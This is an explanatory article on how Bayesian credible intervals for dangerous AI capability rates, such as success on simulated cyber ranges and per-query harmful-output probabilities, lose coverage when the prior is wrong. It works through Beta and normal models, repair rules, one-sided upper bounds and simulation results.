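# How credible intervals for dangerous AI capability rates behave when the prior is wrong

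## What is being estimated, and what a calibrated interval is

A credible interval is a range that an analyst believes, after seeing the data, contains an unknown quantity with a stated probability, usually 95%. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts with a probability distribution over the quantity (the prior) and updates it with the data to get a new distribution (the posterior), which gives the interval. Analysts with different priors usually get nearly the same interval when data are plentiful, but the interval depends heavily on the prior when data are scarce. A poor prior can then produce an interval that is narrow and in the wrong place.

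Evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities mostly work with little data because each trial is slow. In one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours to break into a simulated company network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A dozen attempts is a normal sample for such a test. Evaluators also tend to have an opinion about the answer before they start, and a Bayesian analysis uses that opinion to compute the interval.

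Analysts usually judge the reliability of such intervals by their coverage, which is the share of repeated data sets in which an interval computed the same way each time contains the true value. The share the analyst claims, such as 95%, is the nominal coverage. A method gives calibrated intervals when their actual coverage matches the nominal coverage.

### Three rates with different units

Evaluators use the word "rate" for three quantities that need different data.

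The success probability on a dangerous task is the chance that a model completes the task in a single attempt in a given test set-up. AISI estimates such probabilities with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack. Each probability is specific to the version of the model, the software through which it runs commands, the defences in the range, and the budget of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). An evaluator who changes any of these is estimating a different rate.

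The probability that a query elicits a dangerous output is a rate per query, usually for a model with its safeguards in place. Because language models sample their answers at random, a model can refuse the same question thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a sampled answer to a given query shows the behaviour in question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this chance is small but above zero. They put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained models and sampled 10,000 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next token, and to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. The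 74.0% is a share of questions, and for any one of those questions the probability of a harmful answer per query can be as low as one in several thousand.

Small probabilities per query add up over a deployment. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one dangerous output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. It is easy to confuse with an expected count. Angell and colleagues take a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and correctly expect one harmful output a day on average. The formula they attach to this, however, is the one for the probability of at least one such output, and that probability is about 63%, not 1 (own calculation).

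The arrival rate of new capabilities is the number of times per year, or per model release, that any model crosses a threshold for the first time. Evaluators fix each threshold beforehand, such as the full completion of a range. Data are even scarcer here because each threshold yields at most one first crossing.

One rate can be high while another is low. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, after testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The success probability in that set-up is therefore high, but it is little evidence of how often the public version would comply with a request for the same attack. None of the three rates measures harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs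 to a risk model, which must also include attackers' behaviour, the choice of targets and the path from capability to damage.

### From prior to posterior

Suppose a model has an unknown probability θ of succeeding at a task, and in n independent attempts it succeeds s times and fails f times. The likelihood is the probability of those results given θ, and is proportional to θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1.

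The multiplication is easiest when the prior is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) is a distribution on the values from 0 to 1 with density proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1). Multiplying by the likelihood only adds to the exponents, so the posterior is again a Beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + f).

The parameters a and b therefore act like counts of earlier successes and failures. Their sum is the prior sample size n0, the number of observations the prior is equivalent to. After n attempts, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed success fraction, with weights n0/(n0 + n) and n/(n0 + n). If n0 = 20 and n = 10, the prior mean gets twice the weight of the observed fraction.

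*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) illustrates the update with a Beta(2, 2) prior and a true probability of 0.35. The posterior still looks like the prior after one observation, but after 10,000 it is a narrow bell curve around the observed fraction and the prior no longer matters.

To get a 95% credible interval from the posterior, the analyst can cut 2.5% of the probability from each end (the equal-tailed interval) or take the shortest range that holds 95% (the highest-density interval). All credible intervals calculated below are equal-tailed.

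Arrival rates have a similar update rule. If crossings arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the number in t years follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt. After k crossings in t years, a Gamma(α, β) prior on λ, which has mean α/β, becomes a Gamma(α + k, β + t) posterior. The prior therefore has as much weight as β years of observation in which α crossings occurred.

### Three completions in ten attempts

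In April 2026 AISI published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range named "The Last Ones". The range simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. The steps fall into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. The range had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty.

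Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The binomial calculation uses only the 3 successes and 10 attempts. It counts a run that stalled at step 30 the same as one that stalled at step 5, so the interval leaves out some of what AISI learned from the attempts.

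The first analyst uses a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The posterior is Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 33%. Its 95% interval runs from about 11% to 61%, which is wide because there were only ten attempts.

A hypothetical sceptic with a Beta(1, 19) prior expects a success probability of 5%, with the weight of 20 earlier attempts, one of them successful. The posterior is Beta(4, 26), with a mean of 13% and an interval from about 4% to 27%, which excludes the observed success fraction of 30%.

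| Result | Prior | Posterior | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | Beta(1, 1), flat | Beta(4, 8) | 33% | 11% to 61% |
| 3 of 10 | Beta(1, 19), sceptical | Beta(4, 26) | 13% | 4% to 27% |
| 12 of 12 | Beta(1, 1), flat | Beta(13, 1) | 93% | 75% to 99.8% |
| 12 of 12 | Beta(1, 19), sceptical | Beta(13, 19) | 41% | 25% to 58% |

(Own calculations, assuming independent attempts with one constant success probability.)

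The difference is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a policy required extra safeguards for any model whose success probability is probably above 20%. After the ten attempts, the probability that it is above 20% is 84% under the flat prior and 14% under the sceptical prior. Beta(1, 19) implied only a 3.3% chance of three or more completions in ten, which is a warning that the sceptical prior may be wrong. The interval it produces, from 4% to 27%, does not show how unlikely the result was under that prior.

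The lower half of the table applies the same two priors to a more lopsided result. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs. The upper bound of the sceptic's interval is still only 58%. That bound is hard to defend given the raw record, but it comes from the same arithmetic that made the sceptic's interval for 3 in 10 look merely cautious.

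The rate in the April example was also soon out of date, because AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the same range, which with a flat prior gives an interval from 31% to 83%. With independent flat priors for the two checkpoints, the probability that the newer one has the higher success rate is 90% (own calculation), so the difference could still be due to chance. Pooling the attempts into 9 of 20 would give a narrower interval, but for an average of the two rates, which is of little use if the question is what the current version can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the range, so it has the same interval as the first Mythos checkpoint.

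### Two notions of coverage

Both intervals for the 3-in-10 result follow correctly from their priors. Coverage provides an outside test, and its two versions differ in what they hold fixed.

To define coverage at a fixed rate, suppose that a model's success probability θ is exactly 30% and that evaluators repeat the ten attempts many times, computing an interval from the number of successes each time. The share of those intervals that contain 30% is the coverage at that rate. Each possible θ has its own coverage, which the analyst can compute exactly for ten attempts by adding up the binomial probabilities of the results whose interval contains θ.

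A frequentist confidence interval must reach its nominal coverage at every θ. The standard exact construction for binomial data, the Clopper-Pearson interval, runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 (own calculation). It is wider than the flat-prior interval because it must reach nominal coverage even at the worst-case θ. Haußmann and colleagues point out that credible intervals do not in general have this guarantee.

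Average coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true rate when both the rate and the data vary. The true rate θ is drawn from a generating distribution, the distribution that true rates actually come from, and the data are then drawn given θ. For an institute that tests many models on many tasks, the generating distribution is the spread of true success probabilities across all model-task pairs.

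A prior that equals the generating distribution gives exactly nominal average coverage, and the proof is short. Write π(θ) for the shared distribution, p(D | θ) for the probability of data set D, and C(D) for the 95% credible interval that the analyst computes from D. By definition,

average coverage = Σ ∫ π(θ) p(D | θ) dθ,

where the sum runs over all possible data sets and the integral, for each D, over the values of θ inside C(D). Bayes' rule says that π(θ) p(D | θ) = p(D) π(θ | D), where p(D) is the overall probability of the data set. Substituting gives

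average coverage = Σ p(D) ∫ π(θ | D) dθ.

The integral is now the posterior probability of the interval C(D), which is 0.95 for every D because the analyst chose the interval that way. The probabilities p(D) sum to 1, so the average coverage is also 0.95.

The argument uses no large-sample approximation. It holds for ten attempts as exactly as for ten thousand.

Average coverage of 95% does not guarantee 95% coverage at any single rate, and some values of θ may lie outside every possible interval. With a flat prior and ten attempts, the lowest possible interval comes from zero successes and runs from 0.23% to 28%. If a model's true success probability is 0.1%, no result gives an interval that contains it, so coverage at that rate is zero. Average coverage under a flat generating distribution is still 95%, because that distribution produces rates below 0.23% only 0.23% of the time, and coverage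 above 95% at other rates offsets the misses (own calculations). An evaluator assessing one particular model, whose rate may well be that low, therefore cannot rely on the average.

### Mismatch in location, spread and support

The proof requires the analyst's prior to be the same as the generating distribution. When they differ, the last step fails because the analyst's interval contains 95% of the analyst's posterior but a different share of the posterior based on the generating distribution. A prior is mismatched if it differs from the generating distribution or, when there is only one fixed rate, if it puts little probability near that rate.

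A prior is mismatched in location when it is centred away from the true rates. The prior distance k measures this mismatch as the gap between the prior mean and the true rate, in units of the prior's standard deviation. The sceptical Beta(1, 19) prior has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points, so a true rate of 30% lies at k = 5.3. With ten attempts, 95% intervals from this prior would contain that rate only about 35% of the time (own calculations).

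A mismatch in spread means that the prior is too narrow or too wide, even if its centre is right. Beta(1, 19) and Beta(10, 190) both have a mean of 5%, but the second has a prior sample size of 200, so 3 successes in 10 attempts move its mean only to 6.2%. A prior that is too narrow makes the analyst overconfident, while one that is too wide mostly reduces precision. However, a prior that looks wide on one scale can be badly placed on another. The flat prior fails at a true rate of 0.1% because its mean is 50%, an odd starting point for an event that may happen once in a thousand attempts.

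A mismatch in support is more serious, because more data cannot correct it. The support of a prior is the set of values to which it gives some probability. Since the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, a value with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability. Suppose an analyst is certain that no current model can exceed a 10% success probability on a hardened network, and spreads the prior evenly from 0 to 10%. After 12 completions in 12 runs, the entire posterior still lies below 10%, concentrated near that limit. A thousand further completions would only move it closer to 10%.

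Beta priors with positive parameters give some probability to every interval between 0 and 1, so in principle they avoid this trap. But Beta(1, 19) puts only about two chances in a million above 50% (own calculation), and with a dozen attempts this differs little in practice from zero, though the difference matters in the long run. Under the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, roughly, the prior's influence vanishes as data accumulate, and credible intervals come to coincide with confidence intervals. The theorem requires that the model of the data is correct and that the prior gives some probability density to the neighbourhood of the true rate. The second condition fails if the prior rules out the true rate, but a prior that is only in the wrong place or has the wrong spread can meet it.

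### The dispute over coverage as a standard

Some Bayesians reject coverage as a test of their intervals. On the subjective view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and a 95% credible interval is a range that the person should be 95% sure contains the true value, given the prior and the observed data. Coverage also depends on data sets that nobody observed. The analyst of the April result saw 3 completions in 10 and wants to know about this model, so on this view the interval they would have computed from 7 in 10 is irrelevant. If the prior honestly reflected what the analyst knew, the interval is right, and poor coverage in hypothetical repetitions is no reason to change it.

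This position is coherent as an account of what one person should believe on one occasion, and coverage alone does not refute it. It is weaker when someone relies on many intervals, which testing institutes publish in batches. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly by the British institute and its American counterpart, charts several models' success rates at developing software exploits, each with a 95% confidence interval. A regulator that reads such charts release after release sees actual repetitions. If it reads 200 intervals labelled 95% and 60 of them miss, it has based decisions on 50 more wrong ranges than the 10 it had reason to expect, even if the beliefs behind them were sincere.

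The regulator also did not choose the prior. An interval based on the developer's or evaluator's honest belief is useful to a third party only to the extent that such beliefs have tended to match the facts, which is what coverage measures.

Coverage also matters to a subjective Bayesian. By the proof above, anyone who believes that a prior describes where true rates come from must also expect 95% of the resulting intervals to contain the true rate, on average. If the intervals keep missing more often than that, the believer must accept the misses as evidence against the prior.

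This reply supports average coverage more than coverage at every fixed rate. A regulator that sees a long series of models can tolerate poor coverage at rates that almost never occur. That tolerance is harder to justify if mistakes at those rates do the most damage, or if every evaluator uses the same prior, because the intervals then miss together and in the same direction.

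## How a wrong prior changes coverage, and how fast data repair it

How much a wrong prior lowers coverage at a given true rate depends on the prior sample size n0 and the prior distance k. The normal model has an exact formula for coverage that shows this dependence. It is also a fair approximation for success probabilities and arrival rates, as long as the data contain more than a handful of successes and failures.

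In the normal model, every observation is the true rate θ plus a random error that follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation s. The prior on θ is also a bell curve, with mean m0 and standard deviation s/√n0. An average of n0 observations has exactly that standard deviation, which is why the prior counts as n0 observations. After n observations with average x̄, the posterior is another bell curve with

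mean (n0·m0 + n·x̄)/(n0 + n) and standard deviation s/√(n0 + n).

As with the Beta prior, the prior mean m0 has a weight of n0/(n0 + n), which pulls the interval from x̄ toward m0. The prior also narrows the interval, whose width would otherwise be proportional to s/√n. If n0 and n are both 10, the interval is centred halfway between x̄ and m0 and is 29% narrower than one based on the data alone.

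The interval narrows by the same amount whether the prior mean is right or badly wrong, because the posterior standard deviation does not depend on the observed values. Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014) point out in *Being an informed Bayesian* that the posterior variance therefore cannot reveal a conflict between prior and data in this model, so an analyst cannot detect one from the interval's width alone.

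### Coverage at one true rate

The 95% interval extends z·s/√(n + n0) to each side of the posterior mean, with z = 1.96. It contains θ if the posterior mean misses θ by no more than that. Let d = (m0 − θ)/s be the error of the prior mean in units of the observation standard deviation, and write the data average as x̄ = θ + sZ/√n, where Z is a standard normal variable. The posterior mean then misses θ by s(n0·d + √n·Z)/(n + n0), so the interval contains θ when

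−z√(n + n0) ≤ n0·d + √n·Z ≤ z√(n + n0).

Solving for Z gives the coverage at that true rate:

Φ((z√(n + n0) − n0·d)/√n) − Φ((−z√(n + n0) − n0·d)/√n),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x (own derivation). Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, give an equivalent expression for the probability of a miss.

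The prior distance k is the same error counted in prior standard deviations, so k = |d|√n0. With r = n0/n, the formula becomes

coverage = Φ(z√(1 + r) − k√r) − Φ(−z√(1 + r) − k√r).

Coverage therefore depends only on how far the prior is from the truth and how much weight it has relative to the data, not on the units or the noise level.

*Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (Hoff, 2022) plots this curve for a prior that weighs as much as the data. Coverage is above 95% when the true value is near the prior mean and approaches zero as the true value moves away. By the formula, coverage is 99% at k = 0, 96% at k = 1, 78% at k = 2, 41% at k = 3 and 11% at k = 4 (own calculations). It exceeds 95% near the prior mean because the fixed prior makes the posterior mean vary less between data sets than the posterior standard deviation implies.

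Hoff warns that coverage is poor for outlying groups, which are often the ones people worry about most, such as counties with high levels of radon in homes. Coverage is likewise poor for a model with an unusually strong dangerous capability if the evaluator based the prior on weaker predecessors.

### The repair rule

When n is much larger than n0, the ratio r is small, and the formula simplifies. The factor √(1 + r) is about 1 + r/2, which moves each limit outward by zr/2. This adds zφ(z)·r to the coverage, where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The term k√r shifts both limits in the same direction. The interval loses probability at one end and gains almost as much at the other, because the curve is equally high at both ends. The slope of the curve leaves a net loss of zφ(z)·k²r. Since zφ(z) is 0.1145 for a 95% interval,

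coverage ≈ 0.95 + 0.1145·(n0/n)·(1 − k²) (own derivation).

With plenty of data, coverage is above 95% when the true value is within one prior standard deviation of the prior mean, and below 95% when it is further away. With less data this threshold rises, reaching k = 1.13 when n equals n0. With no data it is 1.96, because the interval is then just the middle 95% of the prior.

A prior whose mean is one prior standard deviation from the truth (k = 1) is about as useful as the n0 observations it nominally represents, because the average of n0 real observations would typically miss the truth by about that much. Reimherr and colleagues also find this equivalence when they measure how many observations a prior is worth using the posterior variance plus the squared error of the posterior mean. By that measure, a prior at k = 1 is worth exactly n0 observations.

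In one of the paper's simulations, the prior has a nominal size of 4 observations and the truth lies four prior standard deviations from the prior mean. With 20 data points, using that prior loses about 9 data points' worth of information. The coverage formula gives 64% coverage for the same case (own calculation).

Their formula also implies that, by this combined measure, a prior is worse than no prior once k² exceeds 3 + 2n0/n, or k of about 1.7 with plentiful data. The limit is stricter for the point estimate alone: the posterior mean has a smaller mean squared error than the data average only while k² is below 2 + n0/n, or k below about 1.4 with plentiful data (own calculations). With plentiful data and k between 1 and 1.4, a prior still improves the estimate but its interval covers too little, so an analyst who judges priors only by the accuracy of their point estimates can accept such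 a prior.

Suppose the prior is worth 10 observations and the truth lies 3.2 prior standard deviations from the prior mean (k² = 10). By the exact formula, coverage rises from 35% at n = 10 to 85% at n = 100 and 94% at n = 1,000. The large-n approximation is close at n = 100, giving 84.7% against the exact 85.3%, but at n = 10 it gives a meaningless negative number.

Setting the loss to one percentage point and solving for n gives the repair rule:

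n ≈ 11.5·n0·(k² − 1), for k above 1 (own derivation).

In the worked case, this is about 1,030 observations, at which the exact coverage is 94.0%. Running 1,030 attempts one after another would take about five years at GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours per break-in.

Overconfidence quickly increases the data needed to repair a wrong prior, because n0 enters the rule twice. If the prior mean stays the same, a larger n0 also shrinks the prior standard deviation and so increases k. Doubling n0 therefore roughly quadruples the data needed. With the prior mean one observation standard deviation from the truth (d = 1), the rule gives about 230 observations at n0 = 5, 1,030 at n0 = 10 and 4,350 at n0 = 20.

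An evaluator with a fixed budget can calculate how much weight to give the prior before coverage falls too far for the planned sample. Suppose there are 12 observations and the prior mean is off by half an observation standard deviation, which is 23 percentage points when the true success probability is 30%. Under the exact normal formula, coverage falls to 94% once the prior sample size reaches a value between 5 and 6 (own calculation).

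A prior's effect depends on the observed data as well as on the prior sample size. *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (Jones, Trangucci and Chen, 2020) separates the information a prior contains from its effect on inference from the observed data, and shows that this effect can vary greatly between data sets. In the normal model, the prior moves the centre of the interval by n0(m0 − x̄)/(n + n0), which is zero if the data average equals the prior mean.

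The normal model assumes a constant s, but the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail attempt is √(θ(1 − θ)), which changes with the success probability θ. For such attempts, k therefore needs adjusting. Under the sceptical Beta(1, 19) prior, a true rate of 30% is 5.3 prior standard deviations above the prior mean (k = 5.3). At that rate, however, s is 46 percentage points, so a normal prior worth 20 observations has a standard deviation of 10 points, about twice that of the Beta prior, and k is only 2.4.

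With this smaller k, the formula gives coverage of 48% for ten attempts and 85% for a hundred. An exact binomial calculation gives 35% and 84% (own calculations). The approximation is close at a hundred attempts but overstates coverage at ten, and it gets worse for rates near zero.

### Averages over many true rates

A prior that matches the generating distribution should give 95% coverage on average, and the formulas can be checked against that. Prior distances then have a mean square of 1, so the correction term 1 − k² averages to zero. The result is also exact for every n. If the signed distances follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance v, the average coverage is

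2Φ(z√((1 + r)/(1 + vr))) − 1 (own derivation),

which is 95% for any amount of data when v = 1. A flat prior is the limit in which n0 goes to zero, and it gives 95% coverage at every true rate in this model. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* likewise treats average coverage under a constant prior as a limit of ordinary priors.

The same expression gives average coverage when the prior has the right centre but the wrong spread. If true rates are spread twice as widely as the analyst assumes, v is 4, and average coverage is 78% when n equals n0, 92% when n is ten times n0 and 94.7% when n is a hundred times n0. If true rates are spread only half as widely as assumed, average coverage is 98.7% when n equals n0. The intervals are then wider than necessary, but their average coverage is not below the stated level.

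The large-n approximation also works for average coverage if k² is replaced by its mean over the generating distribution. When the prior mean is c prior standard deviations from the average true rate, that mean is c² + v, so the effects of errors in location and spread add. For large n, a prior that has the right spread but is off-centre by one standard deviation therefore loses as much average coverage as a well-centred prior with v = 2.

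A prior with the wrong shape can also lower coverage. Armstrong and colleagues study 95% intervals that assume a normal generating distribution with the correct mean and variance. If the true distribution has another shape, the intervals' average coverage can fall to 74%, but no lower.

Coverage reaches that floor when the data have almost no weight, so the interval is nearly the prior mean plus or minus 1.96 prior standard deviations. By Chebyshev's inequality, no distribution can have more than 1/1.96², or 26%, of its probability 1.96 or more standard deviations from its mean.

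Armstrong and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that the loss of coverage stays below five percentage points if the data have a weight of at least 0.3 in the posterior mean, which means n must be at least 0.43 times the prior sample size n0. This requirement is much weaker than the repair rule because it assumes that the prior's mean and variance are correct. Researchers who compare hundreds of schools or neighbourhoods can estimate both from the data. If an evaluator sets them by judgement instead, the five-point limit no longer applies, and coverage can fall to zero.

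### Protecting coverage from the prior

Some methods keep the benefit of a prior and limit the harm when it is wrong. Armstrong and colleagues centre the interval on the usual posterior mean but widen it enough to maintain average coverage for any distribution that could have generated the parameters, as long as it has the given moments. In their simulations with normal errors and estimated moments, the worst average coverage was between 79% and 85% for the standard intervals and near 92% or above for the widened ones.

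If the generating distribution is normal and the data have a weight of at least 0.1, the widened interval is at most 11.4% longer. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) finds that these intervals often have higher coverage than their nominal level, and proposes shorter ones based on the whole generating distribution, as estimated from the data. The shorter intervals' average coverage is exact in the limit, but the remaining error shrinks slowly, at a logarithmic rate.

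Widening protects average coverage over many rates but does not guarantee coverage at each one. Hoff describes an interval that keeps exactly 95% coverage at every true rate and uses the prior only to make the interval shorter where the analyst expects the truth to be. A wrong prior then makes the interval wider but does not change its coverage. Hoff applies it to radon measurements from 916 households in 82 Minnesota counties, basing each county's prior on data from the other counties. The interval was narrower than the standard one in 77 counties, and the standard interval was 30% wider on average.

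Armstrong and colleagues cite a result by the statistician John Pratt that limits such gains. It implies that, in the normal model with a known noise level, a method with 95% coverage at every rate can shorten the usual interval by at most 15% on average, even if the analyst guesses the truth exactly. When a prior shortens the interval by much more than that, the analyst is relying on the prior being right. The radon gains could be larger because the noise level in each county was unknown and many counties had few households.

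### Upper bounds repair more slowly

Safety claims are usually one-sided. A developer or evaluator wants to state that a success probability is no higher than some value, and the dangerous error is a bound that is too low. In the normal model, the 95% upper bound is the posterior mean plus 1.645 posterior standard deviations. If the prior mean is too low by k prior standard deviations, the bound has coverage

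Φ(1.645√(1 + r) − k√r) (own derivation).

In the worked case, with n0 = 10 and k² = 10, the upper bound's coverage is about 20% at n = 10, 77% at n = 100 and 91% at n = 1,000. At n = 1,000, coverage is four percentage points below nominal for the upper bound and one point below for the two-sided interval.

| Prior distance k | Interval, n = n0 | Interval, n = 10·n0 | Interval, n = 100·n0 | Upper bound, n = n0 | Upper bound, n = 10·n0 | Upper bound, n = 100·n0 |
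|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 96% | 95% | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| 1 | 96% | 95% | 95% | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| 2 | 78% | 92% | 95% | 63% | 86% | 93% |
| 3.2 (k² = 10) | 35% | 85% | 94% | 20% | 77% | 91% |
| 5 | 1% | 68% | 92% | under 1% | 56% | 88% |

(Own calculations in the normal model, for a nominal coverage of 95%. The upper bounds assume that the prior mean is below the truth.)

For large n, the coverage of the upper bound is about

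0.95 − 0.103·k·√(n0/n).

The upper bound's coverage loss shrinks as 1/√n, while the two-sided interval's shrinks as 1/n, so halving the loss takes four times the data for the upper bound but only twice the data for the two-sided interval. A prior that is too low shifts both ends of a two-sided interval down, so the interval falls below the true rate more often and above it less often, and the two changes nearly cancel. An upper bound has only one end, so nothing offsets its extra misses.

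When k is 2 or more, it takes roughly 120·n0·k² observations to reduce an upper bound's coverage loss to one percentage point. An exact calculation for the worked case gives about 12,100 observations, nearly twelve times as many as for the two-sided interval (own calculations).

Upper bounds also lose most of the safety margin that two-sided intervals have near the prior mean. When the prior is too low by one standard deviation and n equals n0, coverage is 96% for the two-sided interval but 91% for the upper bound. With 12 observations and a prior mean half an observation standard deviation too low, the upper bound loses a percentage point of coverage at a prior sample size of only about 1.2, compared with between 5 and 6 for the interval (own calculation).

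Good two-sided coverage can hide this problem. In the worked case at n = 1,000, the 95% interval misses the truth in 6.0% of data sets, lying below it in 4.9% and above it in 1.1% (own calculation). A balanced interval would miss 2.5% of the time on each side, so a reader who takes the top of the interval as a cautious limit is wrong almost twice as often as expected. Anyone who checks an evaluator's intervals should count misses above and below separately.

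The direction of the error matters as much as its size. Upper-bound coverage falls short when the evaluator expected less capability than the model has. A prior that is too high by the same distance gives coverage of 99.7% at n = 100 and 97.6% at n = 1,000, so the bound is more cautious than its stated level.

The slower rate also appears in other smooth models with one unknown. *Objective Priors* (Ghosh, 2011) reviews a general expansion of the posterior for such models, in which the prior first enters in a term of order 1/√n, through the slope of its log density near the best estimate. In the normal model, that slope produces the k√(n0/n) in the upper-bound formula.

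Ghosh also shows that, with a single unknown, the prior that removes the term is Jeffreys' prior. It is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how informative one observation is about the unknown. For a normal mean, Jeffreys' prior is flat and gives upper bounds with exact coverage. For a success probability, it is Beta(½, ½), which has a prior sample size of 1. An evaluator whose prior expresses an opinion about a model's capability has to accept the 1/√n error.

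*Discussion of "Objective Priors"* (2011) notes that, for any prior on a single unknown parameter, some choice of credible region brings coverage closer to the stated credible level. This is little help to someone who needs an upper bound, because the region must then run from zero to that bound.

*Rejoinder to "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2012) argues that one-sided confidence bounds are right at their stated rate in the long run, while posterior bounds are typically wrong unless the analyst guessed the prior correctly. This is true of exact coverage, but it treats all wrong priors alike, and the loss of coverage depends on how wrong the prior is. With n = 100·n0, a prior that is too low by one standard deviation reduces an upper bound's coverage by one percentage point, and a prior that is too low by five reduces it by seven.

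### What the Bernstein-von Mises theorem promises

Defenders of informative priors often reply that the prior "washes out" as data accumulate, a claim the Bernstein-von Mises theorem makes precise. As the number of observations n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred at the maximum likelihood estimate (the value under which the data are most probable) with variance 1/(n·I(θ₀)), where θ₀ is the true rate and I(θ₀) is the Fisher information in one observation. The largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any one event tends to zero. Neither the centre nor the variance of the normal distribution depends on the prior, so the coverage of 95% credible intervals approaches 95%.

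The theorem has several conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from the model that the analyst assumes.
- The probabilities in that model vary smoothly with the rate, and the Fisher information is positive.
- Enough data can distinguish the true rate from any rate some distance away.
- The prior has a continuous and positive density near the true rate.

The theorem's condition on the model is much stronger than its condition on the prior. Syring and Martin (2018), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, note that the theorem justifies a claim of calibration when the model is right, and that calibration often fails when the model is wrong. Any normal prior, however badly placed, meets the condition on the prior.

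In the normal model, the prior shifts the centre of the credible interval by an amount that shrinks as 1/n, while the interval's width shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. The shift therefore becomes negligible relative to the width as n grows.

The theorem does not give a sample size at which the prior's influence has fully faded. It fixes the prior first and then lets n grow without limit, whereas an evaluator has a fixed n and may hold any prior. For every n, some prior meets all the theorem's conditions and still produces an interval with coverage near zero. With 1,000 observations, a normal prior that carries as much information as another 1,000 produces an interval with 5% coverage if the truth lies 4.4 prior standard deviations from the prior mean (own calculation). More data would eventually repair the coverage, but the theorem does not rule out this failure at n = 1,000.

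Work on other problems also shows that a prior can matter in finite samples even when it doesn't in the limit. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026) derives one-sided credible intervals for problems where a sample may have missed some species. Under its assumptions, the intervals have correct coverage in the limit whatever the prior settings, but those settings remain crucial to coverage in finite samples. Ghosh similarly writes that the choice of default prior may not matter in very large samples but influences inference in small and moderate ones.

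A useful guarantee for small samples has to include some measure of the prior. *On frequentist coverage errors of Bayesian credible sets in moderately high dimensions* (2018) gives such bounds on the coverage error for regression models with many unknowns. The prior affects these bounds only through a lack-of-flatness function, which measures how much the prior density varies near the true values.

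In the normal model with one unknown, the corresponding measure is k√(n0/n), the change in the logarithm of the prior density over one standard error of the data. It is 0.3 in the worked case at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 10. An evaluator cannot compute it exactly, because k depends on the unknown true rate, but they can calculate how large k would have to be for the interval to fail. For example, if the prior counts for as many observations as the data contain, the coverage of a 95% upper bound falls to 63% when the truth is two prior standard deviations above the prior mean (k = 2).

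## Coverage measured in simulated evaluations

Simulation can measure coverage without the approximations of the normal model. An analyst picks a true rate, generates many artificial data sets from it, computes an interval from each, and counts how many intervals contain the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, did this for small evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates from a chosen distribution and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For each data set, they computed several kinds of interval at 100 nominal levels between 80% and 99.5%.

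### Results with a matched prior

In the simplest experiment, the true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the questions were independent. The Bayesian analysis used the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), which matched the distribution of the true rates.

The usual alternative is an interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed success fraction. Because the standard error is estimated from that same fraction, the interval is unreliable when the fraction is near 0 or 1. For 12 successes in 12 attempts, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval is the single point 100%. For 2 successes in 10, the lower end is negative.

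At every sample size tested, these CLT intervals contained the true rate less often than they should have. At N = 100, the 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, missing it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data thousands of times, also contained it too rarely.

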